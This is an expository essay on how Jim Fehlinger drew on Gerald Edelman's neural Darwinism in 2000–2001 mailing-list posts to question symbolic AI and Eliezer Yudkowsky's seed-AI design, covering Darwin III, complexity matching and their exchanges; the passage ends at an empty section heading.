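# Jim Fehlinger's use of Gerald Edelman's neural Darwinism against symbolic AI designs

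## Edelman's theory of the brain and the AI plan it was set against

In 2000 and 2001, a computer programmer named Jim Fehlinger wrote a series of posts to two internet mailing lists about how minds work and what it would take to build one. He drew mostly on Gerald Edelman, a biologist who held that the brain works by a kind of natural selection among its own circuits. Fehlinger used that theory to question the designs for artificial intelligence that list members were discussing, especially Eliezer Yudkowsky's plan for a program that would make itself smarter by rewriting its own source code. The question between them was how much of a mind a designer can write down in advance and how much has to grow out of a body with needs, moving about in a world.

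Both lists served transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to carry human abilities well past their present limits. The Extropians list was older and covered a wide range of topics, while SL4 focused more on the prospect of superhuman AI. In a typical thread from February 2002, Christian Szegedy (2002) replied to Ben Goertzel in *Re: Seed AI milestones*. Goertzel had sorted self-modification into kinds, from that of the human brain, whose low-level learning machinery stays fixed, up to that of a brain able to rebuild itself at the molecular level.

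Fehlinger (2001), in *Re: Contextualizing seed-AI proposals*, a post of 14 April, called himself an amateur and, worse, "a dilettante". Fehlinger (2000), in *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness (1 of 6)*, which he sent to the Extropians list on 19 June, recalled picking up Edelman's popular book *Bright Air, Brilliant Fire* eight years earlier. The six-part essay began as a review of *A Universe of Consciousness*, which Edelman had just published with Giulio Tononi, and grew to cover Edelman's earlier books. It is mostly exposition, with many quotations and page references. Fehlinger said that he found Edelman's prose tortured and had left two of the books mostly unread, and he warned that Edelman had detractors, including Francis Crick.

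Edelman won a Nobel Prize in 1972 for work in immunology. He then moved to the embryology of the nervous system, and from there to consciousness, which he wanted to explain using only ordinary physics and evolution.

### Selection among neurons

Edelman modelled his theory of the brain on the immune system. Because the body must recognise invaders that neither it nor its ancestors have ever met, it keeps a huge stock of slightly different antibodies rather than a list of known invaders. When a foreign molecule appears, a few antibodies happen to fit it, and the body makes many more of those. It can therefore respond strongly to a molecule of which it had no prior description. Fehlinger (2000), in *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness (3 of 6)*, thought it clear that Edelman had generalised this scheme to the nervous system. The AI researcher William Clancey (1993), in *The Biology of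 Consciousness*, likewise described Edelman as extending his account of immunity into a wider "science of recognition".

Gerald Edelman first put forward his theory of neuronal group selection, or neural Darwinism, in 1978. His summary of it for the journal *Neuron*, *Neural Darwinism* (Edelman, 1993), began from two facts that are hard to reconcile with the idea of the brain as a computer. Individual brains differ from one another far more than an engineer could allow in a machine that has to work reliably. And the world does not reach a newborn animal already divided into objects and events, so the animal has to divide it according to its needs. The theory treats the variation as the raw material an animal uses to sort an unlabelled world.

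Selection starts in the embryo. Genes fix the broad plan of a brain region but leave its fine wiring open. Growing neurons divide, migrate, stick to one another with adhesion molecules, and put out branches and pull them back. In some regions up to 70 per cent of them die, and a neuron's survival depends largely on whether it has connected to a suitable target. The surviving neurons form a patchwork of neuronal groups, which are sets of neighbouring neurons connected more densely to each other than to anything outside. Fehlinger gives Edelman's range as 50 to 10,000 neurons per group. The groups in a region make up its primary repertoire, which differs even between identical twins.

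Edelman wrote that his theory should be abandoned if neuronal groups turned out not to exist. He pointed to experiments on monkeys in which cutting a nerve, or repeatedly stimulating the same patch of skin, shifted the borders of the touch maps in the cortex. The borders stayed sharp to within a cell or two, although the incoming fibres spread much more widely. If neurons had competed individually, cells from the two sides should have been intermixed at the border. In cats, neighbouring visual neurons fired in step, about 40 times a second, while a moving bar was in view. Both findings are good evidence that neurons act together, but synchronised firing cannot show whether selection formed the groups.

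Once most of the anatomy is in place, experience during behaviour strengthens some populations of synapses and weakens others, so that circuits which responded to a certain kind of signal become more likely to respond to it again. These favoured circuits form the secondary repertoire. Edelman acknowledged that the parallel with Darwin is weaker here, because evolution works by differential reproduction, whereas experience works by differential amplification, in which the selected synapses get stronger but do not reproduce.

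All of this depends on what Edelman calls degeneracy, the capacity of structurally different components to produce similar results. Edelman and Reeke's patent, *Categorization automata employing neuronal group selection with reentry*, distinguishes degeneracy from redundancy, in which a machine carries copies of the same part as spares. Spares protect only against breakdown. Because a degenerate system has unlike parts whose responses overlap, it also has some chance of handling a stimulus that nobody planned for.

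The brain still has to coordinate its separate parts. Vision alone uses many maps (sheets of neuronal groups, some of which preserve the layout of the retina), with different areas for colour, motion and form, and anatomists have found no master map where everything meets. Edelman's solution is reentry, continuous parallel signalling back and forth between maps. When an animal handles an object, one map may receive signals from its eyes and another from its skin. Groups that are active at the same time in the two maps strengthen their connections with each other, so the sight of the object later tends to revive the activity that went with its feel. Edelman calls such a pair of maps a classification couple. In *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness (2 of 6)*, Fehlinger (2000) distinguished reentry from feedback in the engineer's sense, which carries a correction along a fixed channel, whereas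 reentry uses many channels in both directions and has no function assigned beforehand. In one simulation that Edelman cites, reentry among nine visual areas was enough to tell apart two or more objects in the same scene, without any supervising area.

In Edelman's account, perception depends on action from the start. As an animal turns its head, reaches, and samples the scene again, what he calls global mappings link its sensory maps to its motor maps.

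Selection also needs a standard of success, which Edelman calls value. Value is an inherited bias, such as "seeing is better than not seeing", that guides which connections grow stronger. In real brains, he attributes this role largely to small, evolutionarily old structures whose fibres spread over most of the brain and release chemicals when something pleasant, painful or new happens. Value favours some outcomes over others, but the animal's categories come from its own history.

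In Edelman's theory, language develops after consciousness and concepts. An animal has primary consciousness if it can connect what it perceives now with a memory of what was good or bad for it. Edelman thinks most mammals, and perhaps some birds, can do this. Such an animal can also have concepts, which he defines as the brain's categories of its own activity, without having language. Speech, formal logic and the idea of a self with a past and a future belong to what he calls higher-order consciousness, which depends on all the earlier capacities.

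### Darwin III

Edelman and his colleagues built these ideas into simulations to test whether they are coherent. Darwin III is a creature simulated on a supercomputer. It sits in one place and has a single movable eye and a four-jointed arm, with touch sensors on the last segment and position sensors in the joints. Clancey gives its size as 50 maps, 50,000 cells and over 620,000 synaptic junctions. The experimenters fixed the anatomy, to stand in for what evolution would have provided, but did not specify the behaviour. One random number generator chose and moved the objects that passed in front of the eye, and another drove the initial activity of the simulated neurons.

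The eye learns to track objects through chance movements. A value network responds when an object stimulates the centre of the retina, and the simulation then strengthens whichever synapses were active shortly before, since they may have caused the movement that brought the object there. Edelman and Reeke's patent describes the wiring for an automaton of this kind. Four pools of motor cells turn the eye right, up, left and down, and each motor cell receives connections from the whole visual field. If an object appears on the left and the eye happens to swing left, the object lands in the centre, the value network fires, and the connection between "object on the left" and "turn left" gains strength. A swing to the right produces no such strengthening. After enough of these episodes, the eye of Darwin III jumped to objects and followed them, although the program contained no instructions for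 doing so.

Reaching works in the same way, with a value network that responds most strongly when the hand is near the object. In the patent what counts is improvement. If S(t) is the raw score at time t, for instance a measure of how close the hand has come, the automaton computes

V(t) = k × [S(t) − S(t − 1)]

where k is a fixed scaling factor, and then averages V over a short sliding window. The smoothed figure governs how much the recently active synapses change. Before training, the tip of Darwin III's arm set off from its starting point in many directions. Afterwards its paths led to the target.

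Darwin III could also sort objects. One network responded to what the eye picked up while the last joint of the arm traced the object's outline. A further value, that more pressure is better than less, kept the joint near the edges. Reentry connected the responses from sight and touch. The experimenters presented 55 objects in eight trials each, and the automaton flailed its arm at some and not at others, separating striped, bumpy objects from those that were smooth or had no stripes.

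No two versions of Darwin III behaved identically, yet versions with similar values drifted towards similar behaviour. When the experimenters removed the value networks, that convergence disappeared. Darwin IV, a simulated nervous system that controlled a real wheeled robot about a metre high, likewise depended on value. The robot learned to collect and sort coloured blocks, but could not do so once they cut the value circuits.

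So selection, reentry and value can work together, and in these machines the first two achieve nothing without value. This result covers only one family of designs and doesn't establish whether brains work this way, or whether a quite different design would track and sort just as well. Edelman conceded that the choice of networks and stimuli might have introduced instructions unnoticed, which was one of his reasons for moving to a robot in a real environment.

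### Selectionism and instructionism

Edelman opposed an approach he called instructionism, in which a designer specifies a system's parts, its categories and its response to each expected input. In a selective system, the designer (or evolution) supplies variety and values, and the categories emerge. Symbolic AI, which builds programs from explicit symbols and rules for combining them, is the clearest example of instruction. An expert system, for instance, starts with its designer's categories and derives all its later conclusions about the world from them. Edelman connected symbolic AI with cognitivism, which Clancey's review defines as the view that reasoning consists only of manipulating semantic representations.

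Edelman had several reasons for denying that the brain is a machine of this sort. A programmer gives a computer's symbols their meaning, but nobody does that for the brain, so a theory in which neurons pass coded messages seems to need a homunculus, a little man inside the head, to read them. Symbols also jump from one value to the next, while the world changes by small degrees and always offers more signals than any symbol captures. Computer engineers suppress small differences between components, and functionalist philosophers hold that only the algorithm matters for psychology, whatever it runs on. Edelman held that selection acts on such differences in the brain, so an account that ignores the tissue misses the mechanism. He criticized the artificial neural networks of the day almost as strongly, because their designers decided in advance what the input and output neurons stood for.

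Edelman objected to categories and rules that a programmer puts in, so he could consistently run his best demonstrations on a supercomputer. Darwin III's programmers specified how a simulated neuron behaves but not what it is for. His objection also left room for conscious artifacts, which he thought possible in principle. Fehlinger quotes his recipe for making one. The builder simulates an animal, including a source of unpredictable variation, and either simulates a world separately or uses the real one. The two then interact with no prior transfer of information between them, and the last step is to "See what happens". Edelman proposed calling machines built this way noetic devices.

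### Yudkowsky's seed AI

Yudkowsky set out his plan in a long web document that readers called CaTAI. In *Coding a Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky (1998) announced a temporary version to the Extropians list on 7 September. It was 210 kilobytes long and, by his estimate, half finished. He announced a new version in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, and gave its subject as general intelligence and the special problems of a seed AI, an AI able to understand and rewrite its own source code. LessWrong's *Seed AI* credits him with coining the term and describes the hope that such a program might begin with very little intelligence and, by rewriting itself many times, reach the human level and beyond.

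A program that rewrites itself has to be good at programming, and Yudkowsky thought humans were not. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* quotes him comparing a human programmer to a blind painter who lacks even a visual cortex and paints a picture one pixel at a time. Our ancestors never had to write code, so evolution gave us no sense for it, but the builders of an AI could give it one. CaTAI calls this sense a codic modality, or codic cortex, by analogy with the visual cortex.

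List members evidently wanted to know what that meant, and Yudkowsky (2000), in *What is a codic cortex?*, answered them on 24 May. The codic cortex perceives code and does not write it. A person reading a program for tic-tac-toe works out what each line ought to do, one at a time, and soon loses track of the code itself. The AI would take in all of the code at once, up to the limits of its working memory, and notice features in it much as the eye notices an edge. One such feature would be a missing check for null pointers (references that lead nowhere), and another, at a much higher level, would be modularity. He suggested running each line on perhaps a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones to build up a statistical picture of what the line does. The AI would next need concepts, such as the concept of tic-tac-toe that all these features fit, before it could start from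 a concept and imagine new code to match.

Yudkowsky thought a modality was helpless on its own and mattered only as part of a larger system that forms concepts. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) later arranged that system in five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. In the May 2000 post he had already warned that programmers who write the higher layers directly as code will never get flexible ones. Edelman could have agreed with that warning, and it makes CaTAI hard to classify as symbolic AI. Fehlinger, who had read the document by April 2001, admitted that he could not tell whether it was symbolic.

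## Fehlinger's case against building minds from symbols

Fehlinger had so much trouble placing CaTAI partly because he came to it with a settled view about language. In *Contextualizing seed-AI proposals*, posted on 12 April, Fehlinger (2001) looked back over some well-known AI programs of about 1970 to 1990, including Eurisko, Automated Mathematician and Copycat, which solved analogy puzzles about strings of letters. As far as he could tell, all of them took in and produced strings of symbols. He asked whether anyone on the list still believed that an AI could operate in a purely linguistic domain. He plainly did not, and his reasons start with what happens when two people talk.

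### Language as shorthand

Fehlinger compared language to a shorthand that works only between people who already share most of what it stands for. Because speaker and listener have similar bodies and brains and have lived through many of the same things, a few words can prompt the listener to rebuild a state of mind close enough to the speaker's own. Fehlinger drew here on the science writer John McCrone's account of the neurobiologist Walter Freeman. Freeman held that a brain brings its whole history to bear on every moment, and McCrone described a word as a token that takes the listener to a particular spot in their own memories.

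Fehlinger's own image was a muffin with raisins. Words pick out the raisins, but most of the muffin has no name, and the raisins stay in place only because the muffin holds them there. He added, from experience, that talking about where a close relationship went wrong is usually pointless because language is too crude.

Fehlinger (2000), in *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness (5 of 6)*, had already argued from evolution that speech is a useful thing that creatures with bodies do among their neighbours, and that the fit between words and world shifts with time, place and context. He doubted that a collection of utterances, with rules for turning them into further utterances but without the speakers, would still encode facts about the world. He compared the hope that it would to the ambition of logicians around 1900 to derive all of mathematics from a few logical principles. His example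 of an AI system built on this hope was Cyc, Douglas Lenat's large store of facts written in symbols, which Fehlinger thought only a marketing department would call intelligent. He suggested that people had once been readier to believe in such programs because fluent language had always come from other humans, with experience behind it.

Clancey's review, from which Fehlinger took his definition of cognitivism, includes a case that shows what words without that experience might look like. In 1913, two French doctors described a Mr Baud, who could remember nothing specific beyond the past twenty seconds. Asked when he had last seen his mistress, whom he said he visited every Saturday, he answered "Last Saturday", although he had not left the hospital for thirteen years. Clancey compared him to a program with a stock of definitions and scripts. Mr Baud knew what he typically did and reasoned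 correctly from it, but he had no idea what day it was, so "last Saturday" did not refer to any particular day. The comparison is limited because he had learned his words in the ordinary way, with a body and a past.

In the fourth part of the essay, Fehlinger (2000) supports his argument by quoting three of Edelman's maxims from *A Universe of Consciousness*: being comes before describing, doing comes before understanding, and selectionism precedes logic. Animals solve problems that they cannot understand logically, and children speak before they know anything about syntax. Edelman therefore argued that linguistic models of the mind result from thought and cannot be its basis. He also held that events are "denser than any possible scientific description".

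Together, these points make a strong argument against a mind that consists only of sentences. A sentence works because the hearer already has most of what it conveys. That background cannot just be more sentences, since animals and infants have much of it without language. A machine that stores only sentences therefore has the words but not the background they call up, and adding more sentences does not help because each one relies on that same background.

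The argument is weaker as a guide to what engineers can build. Evolution produced bodies first and logic last, but engineers need not follow the same order. Fehlinger himself asked whether they might graft the logical and linguistic behaviour of human beings onto digital computers without "all the baggage" that came first in evolution, and he wrote that a negative answer "remains unproven". Edelman was far more confident that this shortcut would fail.

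### Complexity matching

Edelman and Tononi tried to put the idea that a message works by stirring up what the receiver already has into mathematical terms. They began with entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A unit that is on half the time and off half the time, at random, has an entropy of one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two units A and B,

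I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

where H(A) is the entropy of A and H(A|B) is the entropy left for someone who already knows the state of B.

If the two units switch on and off independently, knowing B doesn't help in guessing A, so their mutual information is zero. If they always match, knowing B is enough to know A, and the mutual information is one bit. If they match nine times out of ten, it is about 0.53 bits.

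Neuroscientists often apply this formula to a stimulus and the brain's response to it. *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* calls the result extrinsic information, because it depends on something outside the system and reflects an outside observer's viewpoint. Edelman and Tononi wanted a measure that needed no observer, since the brain has none inside it to read its states. They therefore imagined dividing the brain in two and measuring how much each part's activity depends on the other's. They averaged this mutual information over every possible division and called the result neural complexity.

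With two units, only one cut is possible, so the complexity is I(A; B). In larger systems, the average is higher when the units combine specialisation with contact. A hundred independent units score zero, and a hundred that always switch on and off together score one bit at each cut, because the whole system has only two states. In the essay, Fehlinger described a simulation of visual cortex that showed both extremes. With few connections between groups, the activity looked like snow on a television screen. When every group was connected uniformly to every other, it looked like black and white bands rolling across the screen. With the connections of a normal adult cortex, the patterns kept changing but stayed organised, and complexity was highest.

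Complexity matching is the change in neural complexity when a stimulus arrives. Edelman and Tononi did not develop it in formal detail, but the two units can illustrate it with a signal that is present half the time. While present, the signal makes the units match, but they may both be on or both be off. The complexity of the pair rises from zero to one bit whenever the signal arrives, but an observer who looks at the units once gains only about 0.31 bits of information about whether the signal is present. The signal therefore changes the relations inside the system by more than an observer can learn about the signal from the system's state.

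Edelman and Tononi's everyday example, which Fehlinger quoted in both texts, is a Chinese character. It may send the same pattern of light to the eyes of someone who reads Chinese and someone who reads only English, but it means something only to the Chinese reader. If the meaning lay in the message, both readers should find it. Edelman and Tononi concluded that the character amplifies interactions that earlier experience has built into the Chinese reader's brain.

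The example is good evidence that meaning depends on the receiver, but much weaker evidence that the receiver has to be a selectional brain, since a program with a Chinese dictionary also responds to the character differently from a program without one. The measure also records how much changes inside the receiver, and a large change could have little to do with the world outside it.

Tononi's later work on integrated information theory takes up this second problem. *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (2024) uses simple simulated systems to argue that a stimulus triggers a state and the system's own connections supply its interpretation. *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) accepts that a dreamt fire and a real one can therefore have much the same meaning. On this account, the history of the connections ties such meanings to the world. Correlated inputs strengthen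 some connections during waking life, and sleep weakens connections overall. The answer is still selectionist, because after many cycles the brain keeps the meanings that match its surroundings.

### Sorting the passages of CaTAI

Using this view of language, Fehlinger went through version 2.2 of CaTAI and copied out passages under three headings. He said he skipped faster and faster as he went on. Ten passages, one of them from another of Yudkowsky's documents, seemed cognitivist to him. Eleven seemed post-cognitivist, and six seemed to be both.

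Fehlinger counted several passages as cognitivist. One describes an AI in a world of billiard balls, whose world-model is everything it knows about the balls' positions, velocities, radii and masses. Another calls for a designer who knows the full requirements in advance. In a third, Yudkowsky wrote that he was instinctively suspicious of proposals to solve a problem with a neural net, because anyone who really understood the problem "wouldn't be using neural nets".

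Yudkowsky's post-cognitivist passages read much like Edelman. He mocked classical AI for representing a light bulb by a single token named light-bulb, and wrote that any form of cognition that can be formalised mathematically is "too simple to contribute materially to intelligence". He pointed out that nobody is born with experience of butterflies, but people are born with a visual cortex that lets them see and remember butterflies. In his account, abstract thoughts must build on "a layer cake of ideas" that starts with the senses.

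In the mixed group, Fehlinger added puzzled comments in brackets. Yudkowsky had written of concepts that grow out of rich sensory experience through "grounding definitions", and Fehlinger put two question marks after the phrase, since a definition is made of words. Yudkowsky had also proposed to "sit down and write the code" for features that evolution took millions of years to produce. Fehlinger remarked that some might think such code too high-level to be what a mind is made of.

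The lists show a real tension, but they also mix two questions. The first is whether knowledge consists of sentences, and the passages on light bulbs and butterflies leave little doubt that Yudkowsky thought it did not. The second is how much of the mind a designer should specify in advance, and he was much more willing than Edelman to do so. These two answers are consistent. Several passages on the cognitivist list, including a plain statement that a seed AI must understand and rewrite its own source code, bear only on the second question.

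Fehlinger explained the tension by saying that Yudkowsky had noticed the trouble with classical AI but could not abandon it, because an AI that improves itself needs something in itself to inspect and change. The codic cortex needed source code to inspect, and Yudkowsky wanted that code in a form that "both human programmers and the AI can understand and manipulate". He needed self-improvement because it was his route to the Singularity, which in Fehlinger's reading he saw as the salvation of the human race. Yudkowsky had also imagined a human researcher with access to their own "neural source code", and Fehlinger asked what would follow if no such code existed.

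He worried that this might sound like "a gross impertinence", and as a claim about another man's motives it proves nothing about the design. But there is a serious technical point behind it. In Darwin III, Edelman's simulated creature, the skill of following objects was stored in the adjusted synapses, not in the program. A codic cortex that took in every line of that program would see how the learning worked but miss most of what the creature had learned. It might still improve the creature by finding a better learning rule. But rewriting source code gives an AI the most direct control over its own thinking when that thinking is written in the code, and Fehlinger had argued against that kind of mind.

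### Feelings, values and code

In a footnote to the April post, Fehlinger objected to another wish he found in CaTAI and in much science fiction, for a mind free of human emotional weakness. He recalled Forbin, the scientist in *Colossus*, who wanted "an impartial, emotionless machine". Yudkowsky had written that a synthetic mind, having no political instincts and no tendency to rationalise, could run human civilization without the dead ends that politics imposes. Fehlinger said only that this was "profoundly out of sync" with recent thinking about human intelligence.

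Fehlinger gives the argument missing from the footnote in the third part of his essay, where he describes a conscious animal as continually answering three questions: what is out there now, how do I feel about it, and what shall I do about it? The outcome of each action, good or bad, changes how the animal will feel and act the next time it meets a similar scene. Without feeling, it would lose its means of learning which actions are worth repeating. This is a strong argument against a reasoner with no values, but a weaker one against what Yudkowsky actually wrote, because a mind could have strong values and still lack the habit of making excuses for itself.

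The codic cortex raised a harder problem about value. In *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness (6 of 6)*, Fehlinger (2000) asked how anyone following Edelman's scheme would choose values for a sense of code. Edelman had summed up the values of his robot Darwin IV as "Blue is bad, red is good". Fehlinger wrote that it seemed a bit of a leap from there to a judgment about programming languages such as "COBOL is bad, Java is good".

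The values in Edelman's automata are things a simple circuit can register, such as light at the centre of the eye or pressure on the arm. A programmer could find equally simple values for code, such as preferring a program that finishes to one that hangs, but these are a poor guide to whether the program is any good. A value such as "well-designed code is better" would be far more useful, but a circuit could register it only if someone had already built in the ability to judge designs. Fehlinger thought this brought back all the difficulties of traditional AI in concentrated form, because the machine was supposed to program a successor that was better at programming than itself.

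In his May 2000 post, Yudkowsky described the features a codic cortex would detect as no more goal-oriented than the edge of a knife. On that view, values would belong elsewhere in the AI. In Edelman's theory, perception and values can't be separated this way, because value guides the formation of perceptual categories from the start.

### Where Fehlinger doubted Edelman

Fehlinger did not accept everything in Edelman's theory either. He found the account of how sensory maps work together clear and persuasive, but thought the later parts vaguer. The step at which the brain begins to categorise its own activity, and so acquires concepts, struck him as something of a deus ex machina. This gap is awkward because concepts have to connect perception with language.

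Fehlinger's most important doubt was about Edelman's contrast between selection and instruction. On first reading, he preferred this contrast to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules. He thought Searle's story begged the question of whether an algorithm could understand a language, while Edelman at least described a difference in how the two kinds of system acquire their categories. On further reflection, the difference seemed less clear-cut to him.

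Natural selection has produced a living animal's body, senses and values, but people choose all of these in a simulation, along with the size and fineness of the repertoires. Fehlinger asked at what point a value becomes so specific that choosing it amounts to programming a category. Edelman's own robot raises this question. "Seeing is better than not seeing" leaves almost everything open, whereas "Blue is bad, red is good" already separates two classes of object and marks one as bad and the other as good. The designer has therefore done some of the sorting, although the robot still has to learn what to do about the objects.

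Fehlinger called this "an empirical question", which people would answer by building such systems and watching them. Experiments could show how much behaviour grows from a given set of values, but they could not by themselves show where instruction begins, because that also depends on how much of the designer's help one is willing to call a value.

Fehlinger expected designers to take shortcuts for economic reasons in any case. A robot that develops from very simple values will cost more than one programmed for a limited job, and he doubted that investors would pay the difference just because a product contained "the seed of a 'soul'".

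### The selectional penalty

Fehlinger also did not claim that a mind of Edelman's kind could not run on a computer. Edelman himself had a practical doubt about whether the supercomputers of his day could run one. Real brains get their fine-grained variety from the shapes and chemistry of living cells. Hardware made of simple, regular parts has to calculate that variety, and Fehlinger called this extra computation the selectional penalty.

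For a rough estimate he used figures from CaTAI. Yudkowsky had cited a design for a one-kilogram computer, which future nanotechnology might make possible, with 10^12 processors each performing 10^9 operations a second. That gives 10^21 operations a second. For the brain, he took 100 trillion synapses firing 200 times a second and put the total at about 10^17. (The exact product is 2 × 10^16, so he had rounded up generously.) Dividing one by the other,

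10^21 / 10^17 = 10^4

The computer could therefore perform 10,000 operations for each one that CaTAI attributes to the brain and still match the brain's speed. Fehlinger thought that with hardware like this, it might make economic sense to use that much extra computation to imitate the brain's fine structure.

The calculation gives the computing power available, but not how much would be needed to imitate the relevant chemistry. The same computer would run a hundred times too slowly if the imitation took a million operations for each one in the brain, but would have capacity to spare if it took only a hundred. Fehlinger said that only experiment could determine the number. He also thought that the first conscious artifacts might be biological, perhaps using engineered cells that multiply and wire themselves together as an embryo's neurons do, which would avoid the problem of connecting billions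 of tiny parts.

### What "non-algorithmic" can mean

Edelman sometimes drew a sharper contrast with computers than this allows. Fehlinger reports that Edelman told the journalist John Horgan in an interview that Darwin IV is not a computer, if a computer is something driven by algorithms. *A Universe of Consciousness* conjectures that there are only two fundamental kinds of system for patterning thought, selectional systems and Turing machines (idealised computers that follow rules one step at a time). Readers could easily conclude that no computer program could do what a selectional brain does.

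Edelman's simulations rule out that reading for the systems he built. Darwin III ran on a digital computer, and even its chance events came from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number. Edelman did say that anyone who wanted true randomness could connect the computer to a radioactive source, but the program would still follow its rules, with unpredictable input. The selectional penalty also makes sense only if a computer can simulate selectional systems, since otherwise there would be no amount of computation to estimate.

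By April 2001 Fehlinger was putting the point more strongly, complaining of "self-imposed blinders" among people who thought an AI had to be digital. He said everyone should half expect a turn away from the digital, computational model. His argument about language doesn't require such a turn. Even if sentences are the wrong material for a mind, as he argued, a digital computer can represent many other things, including the synapses of Darwin III.

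Darwin III is still "non-algorithmic" in a narrower sense, because nobody wrote it a procedure for following an object. In that sense, the term describes what the designers left out of the program, and if Fehlinger was right about values, how much they leave out can vary.

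## How Yudkowsky, Finney and others replied

The first reply already addressed how much a designer should leave out. On 19 June 2000, the day Fehlinger posted his essay on Edelman, Yudkowsky answered its last part after what he called a skim. Fehlinger had remarked that the title *Coding a Transhuman AI* (CaTAI) sounded top-down, and Yudkowsky conceded the point. He wrote that the whole point of CaTAI was to divide intelligence into functions so that programmers would know what they were doing as they wrote each line. But he added that this method left open which layers of the mind the programmers would write and which the AI would acquire by training and learning.

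That qualification makes Yudkowsky's approach closer to Edelman's than "top-down" suggests, since Darwin III's designers also planned its parts and left its behaviour to training. But Yudkowsky wanted to plan many more functions, and much higher-level ones.

### Perceiving code

Fehlinger had complained that a "codic cortex" stretched the usual notion of a sense. Yudkowsky replied that he was using the term in exactly its standard meaning. He argued that people who regain their sight after long blindness have to work out consciously what they are looking at, yet nobody concludes that vision is an abstract task. Programmers, in his view, reason their way through code only because they lack the right cortex for it. He repeated that the codic cortex would not write programs, any more than the visual cortex designs skyscrapers.

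The comparison explains why a task might feel abstract to someone who lacks the sense for it, but it can't show that a sense for code is possible. We know seeing can be effortless because most people do it, whereas no creature has yet perceived a program that way.

Yudkowsky also discussed how anyone would choose values for such a sense. He said that an AI that could program a better programmer than itself was the final goal, not the starting point. Programmers would first code the modality, then train the concepts, then teach the thoughts, beginning with an AI that could perceive a single function. He said COBOL style and Java style would look as different to a mature codic cortex as a smooth texture and a wavy one.

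This reply addresses the worry that the job is too big to begin. It does not address the worry about value, because being able to tell smooth from wavy gives a system no reason to prefer either. Darwin III needed a built-in preference just to learn to follow an object with its eye.

### The green hotdog

The fuller exchange came in April 2001, after Fehlinger asked which side CaTAI was on. Yudkowsky answered the same evening, 12 April, that he must be a "post-post-cognitivist" and was well out of the old debate about symbols. He then described the mind as a set of layers in which code implements the sensory modalities, modalities supply the material for concepts, structures of concepts make up thoughts, and thoughts make up problem-solving and the stream of consciousness. He thought classical AI had captured only the structure that joins concepts, which was the least interesting part, and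 that its tokens in LISP, a programming language popular in AI, merely marked where concepts should have been.

Yudkowsky's example was the phrase "green hotdog". A listener knows from syntax that the adjective modifies the noun. The concept "hotdog" fires first, then "green" fires and modifies it, producing a picture of a green hotdog mapped across the neurons of the visual cortex. He thought that most of the mind's power to represent things lay in this picture. He wrote that pure deduction sometimes works, but that nobody can learn a new concept without being able to reconstruct sensory experience.

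This is very close to Fehlinger's own account of language, in which a few words prompt the hearer to rebuild something much richer than the words. Yudkowsky clearly had no faith in a purely linguistic AI either. But his example starts with a listener who already has a visual cortex and a concept of hotdogs. Edelman's theory is mostly about how an animal acquires these through selection and value in a moving body, and Yudkowsky addressed that only by giving the order of the layers. The example is also convenient, because "former hotdog" has the same grammar but no change to the picture corresponds to "former".

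Connectionist AI is made from networks of simple units that learn by changing the strengths of their connections. Yudkowsky answered the question of whether CaTAI was symbolic or connectionist with "a resounding 'No'" and called the choice a false dichotomy that had helped to cripple the field.

He wrote more briefly about emotions, which he said give people some powerful mental abilities but also let evolution manipulate their goals. He argued that an AI could get the same abilities by plain reasoning, without having its goals manipulated this way. A human without emotions is stupid, in his view, but an AI without them would reason and choose in other ways.

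On 18 April Yudkowsky returned to Fehlinger's footnote about emotionless machines, this time with ten links to his web pages on friendly AI. Six led to a page on anthropomorphism, the mistake of expecting an AI to have traits that evolution gave to humans. That is a reasonable answer on selfishness or political instinct, which an AI need not share. But Fehlinger had raised a different problem in his essay, that an animal without feelings couldn't learn which actions are worth repeating. Yudkowsky's AI would still have a goal system, and so a standard of success. He didn't explain whether goals separate from perception could guide how the AI forms categories, as value does in Edelman's theory.

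### "Too static"

On 14 April Fehlinger replied that the old debate was far from settled and that nobody who hoped to contribute to AI could stay out of it. He wrote that the choice between symbolic and connectionist AI wasn't the point. He found Yudkowsky's stack "too static" and thought it came dangerously close to the LISP-token mistake that Yudkowsky had mocked.

To explain what was missing, Fehlinger quoted several paragraphs from McCrone's book *Going Inside*. McCrone wrote that information stays fixed where a computer stores it, but has to develop in a brain. He compared the brain's machinery with DNA, which specifies a mixture of proteins so precisely that they assemble into the same kind of cell even though they move at random. Synapses, neurons and maps likewise produce order from fluid activity. None can reach a meaningful state alone, because each depends on the whole stack settling.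 By then, a neuron's activity reflects the rest of the brain's response as much as the stimulus. Fehlinger insisted that he wasn't lapsing into mysticism and allowed that a big enough computer might one day simulate all of this.

Yudkowsky objected within hours that his model had four layers of behaviour, not counting the code. Each layer would have some emergent and some deliberate behaviour, but none would merely copy the one below.

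Yudkowsky's count of layers answers a charge of crudeness, which isn't quite the charge Fehlinger had made. A system can have any number of levels and still pass finished results from each to the next, whereas on McCrone's account no level finishes until the others do. Yudkowsky's hotdog example would have been a better reply. In it, concepts act back on the visual cortex and change what it holds, and this two-way traffic resembles Edelman's reentry. The resemblance is limited, because the words fire in a fixed order, while in Edelman's theory all the maps signal at once.

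Yudkowsky's larger complaint was about what he called the Physicist's Paradigm, the idea that intelligence must come from one major trick. The idea that many little tricks would be enough annoyed him almost as much. He wrote that intelligence needs many major tricks, and that someone who has found several can't be sure there aren't more. In his view, people fought over language because they attributed an enormous amount of function to the few parts of the mind they knew about, whether LISP tokens or neural networks. He ranked the role of symbols among the ten most important things he knew about AI, but not the top five. If the mind turned out to need another layer, he would add it.

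This criticism applies only partly to Edelman. He made selection the central principle of the brain, but his theory also relies on reentry and value.

Fehlinger had also warned Yudkowsky against his "burning desire" for a rocket fuel to power the Singularity, and told him that the truth had to come first. Yudkowsky replied that his motive also left him free to change theories at will. Since he already believed that a successful AI would save the human race, he had no need to attach moral weight to any particular theory of how to build one. This is a fair defence of his choice among theories, but his April replies did not address Fehlinger's question about what would follow if the brain had no "neural source code".

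### Physics envy and the eye

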